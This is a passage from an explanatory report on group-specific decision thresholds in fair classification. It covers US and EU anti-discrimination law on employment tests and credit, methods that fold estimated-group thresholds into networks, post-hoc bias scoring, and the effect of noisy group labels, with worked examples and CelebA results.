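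The ban is in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011) and remains in force. Employers and referral agencies may not adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban on adjusting scores covers the GATB percentiles, and the ban on different cutoffs covers group thresholds. The ban on otherwise altering results is probably broad enough to cover randomly changing decisions at rates that differ by group, as Hardt and colleagues' method does for yes/no classifiers. Other statutes govern age and disability, which are not on the list.

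Several questions remain open:

- **What counts as a test.** The Act does not define an employment-related test, so it is unclear whether a model that scores CVs is one. An employer gains little if it isn't, because the next subsection of the Code makes it unlawful for race or sex to be a motivating factor in an employment decision.
- **Steps after the test.** The Wisconsin Attorney General's *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992), a formal legal opinion, concluded that the state could keep "expanded certification", which adds candidates from under-represented groups to a shortlist. The opinion relied partly on Senator Kennedy's description of a cut-off as the minimum score needed to be considered. It does not bind federal courts.
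- **Physical tests.** In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court accepted that the FBI could require 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female ones, if both standards demanded the same level of fitness. No court has extended this reasoning to race or to written tests.

Employers are also liable for tests that exclude one group disproportionately and aren't necessary for the job, a rule called disparate impact. They cannot avoid this liability by discarding unwelcome results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because too few minority candidates had passed. An employer takes less legal risk if it looks for a more accurate or less unequal test before anyone takes it, then applies one cut-off to everyone.

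### Credit and the European Union

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and other listed traits in any aspect of a credit transaction. A lender that applied the race-specific thresholds from Hardt and colleagues' FICO study to real applicants would therefore almost certainly break the law. Age is a partial exception, since a statistically sound scoring system may use it as long as an elderly applicant's age does not count against them.

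Until 2026, the rules also pressed lenders to reduce gaps between groups through an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it harmed one group disproportionately without adequate justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which concludes that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let companies lend to groups who would probably not get credit on ordinary terms. Such a programme could resemble a lower cut-off for one group. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

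This position may not last, because fair-housing groups and two firms that test lending models for bias have sued, arguing that the statute permits disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. A victory could restore the effects test, but it would not make separate cut-offs by race lawful in ordinary lending.

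European Union law prohibits treating a person less favourably because of race (Directive 2000/43/EC) or sex (Directive 2006/54/EC in employment and Directive 2004/113/EC in services such as loans). Using a separate cut-off for each group does this. Member states may adopt measures to compensate for disadvantage, but the Court of Justice reads this exception narrowly. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred adequately qualified candidates of the under-represented sex to better-qualified ones. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Neither case concerned an algorithm, so it is unsettled whether a national measure could authorise group thresholds.

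European data protection law also restricts the use of racial data, particularly in fully automated decisions. But the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This makes it easier to measure a gap between groups, but it creates no exception to the equality directives.

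### Estimating the group

Some methods need no group label at decision time because they estimate the group from the other features. Delaney and colleagues train a second classifier to predict the group and set a threshold for each predicted group. They choose these thresholds on held-out records that include the true groups, so the thresholds account for the second classifier's mistakes.

For images and text, they fold the thresholds into the network itself, a technique that Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues introduced for demographic parity in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022). The network turns each picture x into a list of features, B(x). One output layer, f, predicts the label and another, g, predicts the group:

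f(x) = w_f · B(x) + b_f

g(x) = w_g · B(x) + b_g

With t as the thresholds, the decision is positive if f(x) − t · g(x) ≥ 0. Both layers are linear in the same features, so this is the same as

(w_f − t · w_g) · B(x) + (b_f − t · b_g) ≥ 0

A single layer with these combined weights makes the same decisions, and the finished network has no separate group output. Suppose men's logits for blond hair are 3 too low and g estimates whether the person is a man, with 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. With t = −3, the combined layer adds 3 to the logit when g is 1, 1.5 when g is 0.5 and nothing when g is 0. Delaney and colleagues train g with a squared loss, which keeps most estimates close to 0 or 1, so the combined layer behaves almost as if each group had its own threshold.

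The CelebA results described earlier for labels that depend on sex come from this method. On labels that annotators had applied inconsistently, it reduced the TPR gap from 21.9 points to 2.4, while accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.1%. The best of three training methods left a gap of 17.2 points. The team also required a TPR of at least 75% for both sexes. Across 26 labels, the combined network had an accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary network with one lower cut-off for everyone.

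A person's sex is usually clear from a photograph, but a short message gives much less information about its author or subject. On a set of comments labelled for toxicity, the TPR gap between religious groups was 7.3 points before correction. When the team maximised the F1 score, thresholds based on the predicted group reduced the gap to 3.8 points, and thresholds based on the recorded group reduced it to 0.8. Using recorded groups had no such advantage on the Twitter messages.

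### A bias score for each person

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, start from the most accurate decisions and work out which ones to reverse. If a decision about person x is correct with probability p, reversing it changes the chance of being right from p to 1 − p. The expected loss is

η(x) = 2p − 1

For demographic parity between groups A and B, reversing the decision narrows the gap in proportion to

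f(x) = ± [P(A given x) / P(A) − P(B given x) / P(B)]

with a plus for a positive decision and a minus for a negative one, if A has the higher selection rate. (This f is unrelated to the network output above.) The bias score is f(x) / η(x), the fairness gained per unit of accuracy lost. The best rule reverses every decision whose bias score is above a cut-off.

In this invented example, the groups are of equal size and the usual threshold is 0.5.

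| Score | Estimated chance of belonging to A | Decision | η | f | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | Approve | 0.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 10% | Reject | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 100% | Approve | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 75% | Approve | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 10% | Approve | 0.4 | −1.6 | −4.0 |

The rule reverses the first person's approval first, then the second person's rejection. It never reverses the last approval, because that would widen the gap. If the features determine everyone's group, the rule becomes an ordinary threshold for each group. Menon and Williamson had derived equivalent rules for demographic parity and equal opportunity. Chen and colleagues extend the result to equalized odds. Each person then has two bias scores, and the program fits a straight line that separates the decisions to reverse from the rest.

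They tested this on CelebA with a ResNet-18 that estimated the label and the sensitive trait together. The table shows accuracy and, after the comma, the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps between men and women, in percentage points. They allowed a gap of 1 point on the validation images. The last column shows results for a training method that Park and colleagues designed for faces.

| Label | No correction | Bias scores | Hardt et al. | Park et al. |
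|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 81.9%, 23.8 | 79.3%, 4.0 | 71.7%, 3.8 | 79.1%, 6.5 |
| Big nose | 84.1%, 44.9 | 83.2%, 1.7 | 78.2%, 0.5 | 82.9%, 5.0 |
| Bags under eyes | 85.2%, 19.0 | 83.1%, 1.7 | 80.2%, 1.7 | 83.4%, 3.0 |

The method of Hardt and colleagues used the true sex label for each test picture and still lost more accuracy. Knowing the group cannot make the best possible rule worse, so the extra loss must come from the version of the method tested, as it probably did in Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's comparison. For "attractive", a looser limit of 5 points gave higher accuracy (80.1%) and a smaller test gap (2.2 points) than the 1-point limit, which shows how much chance affects differences of this size.

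In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) run a trained model twice for each person, once with each value of the group column, and average the two scores, so they don't need to estimate the person's group. On three tabular datasets, accuracy stayed within half a point of the original and the gap in selection rates fell by at most 38%. Averaging removes only the direct effect of the group column, so differences that come through correlated features remain, as they do when the column is deleted.

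### Using the group indirectly

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) object to methods that use the group while building a model but not when applying it. *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* shows that such a model can equalise selection rates only by relying on features that correlate with the group, even if these are irrelevant to the outcome. In the paper's invented hiring example, men have more work experience on average than women and also shorter hair. An ordinary classifier uses experience alone and hires more men. A model trained to equalise hiring rates, but not given applicants' sex when it is applied, gives extra credit for long hair. It therefore hires some long-haired men whom the ordinary classifier would reject, and rejects some short-haired women whom the ordinary classifier would hire.

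They add that a model without access to the group can at best match the accuracy of group thresholds. The bias scores show where the extra loss of accuracy comes from. Reversing the fourth person's approval loses as much expected accuracy as reversing the first person's, but narrows the gap only half as much, because the fourth person may not belong to A.

One reply is that the comparison doesn't matter where the law or a lack of data rules out group thresholds. Chen and colleagues' rule is then the most accurate one available, given good probability estimates. Their CelebA results also suggest that it loses little accuracy when the group is easy to infer, about one point for "big nose". But Lipton and colleagues say such a rule is really a group threshold, and it comes closer to one as the group becomes easier to infer.

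Delaney and colleagues largely accept this criticism. They describe their tool as performing "a form of positive discrimination" and warn that it may be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons. Lohaus and colleagues argue that training penalties work the same way. The more strongly they trained a network to satisfy demographic parity, the more accurately they could recover race or sex from its internal features. They conclude that both approaches are likely unlawful in many situations under American law.

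A court that examined only a model's inputs might miss a folded threshold. But the designer has chosen t separately for each group to change how the groups fare, and the 1991 ban has no exception for estimated race or sex. Arévalo and Oliva's averaging is easier to defend because two people who differ only in the group column always get the same score.

### Errors in the group labels

Even when a decision maker is allowed to use the group, the records used to fit the rule may contain wrong group labels. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies the yes/no version of Hardt and colleagues' method when group labels are noisy during fitting but correct at decision time.

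Suppose a model's TPR is 74% in group A and 49% in group B, with equally many truly positive people in each. If 20% of the group labels are wrong at random, the TPRs appear to be 69% (0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 49) and 54%, because each recorded group includes people from the other. A lender that closes this smaller gap by withdrawing approvals in A at random keeps 78% of them (54 / 69). When it applies the rule to correctly labelled applicants, A's TPR is 58% and B's is still 49%, so the true gap shrinks from 25 points to 9. With correct labels, the lender would have closed the gap completely but kept only 66% of A's approvals.

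Awasthi and colleagues proved that noisy labels never make either error-rate gap larger than it was before the correction if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same true group and outcome, mistakes in the label are unrelated to the model's prediction.
- For each outcome, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups add up to no more than 100%.

The second condition is easy to meet. If 10% of women and 30% of men have the wrong label, the two rates sum to 40%. When the labels are pure noise, the groups look identical and the method normally leaves the model unchanged. In most of their experiments, fitting with noisy labels gave no higher error than fitting with correct ones, since a weaker correction changes fewer decisions. They proved this for the special case of balanced groups and outcomes.

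The first condition is harder to meet, and even a moderate violation can leave the groups further apart than before. The condition is plausible when a lender guesses race from surnames and predicts repayment from income. It is more doubtful when the guess also uses addresses, because neighbourhood is related to income as well as race. A face network that infers both hair colour and sex from the same features is also likely to violate it. Delaney and colleagues don't rely on this guarantee, because they fit the thresholds on records with true labels and use estimates only afterwards. The guarantee also assumes known probabilities, so it does not cover sampling error from having few positive cases in a small group.
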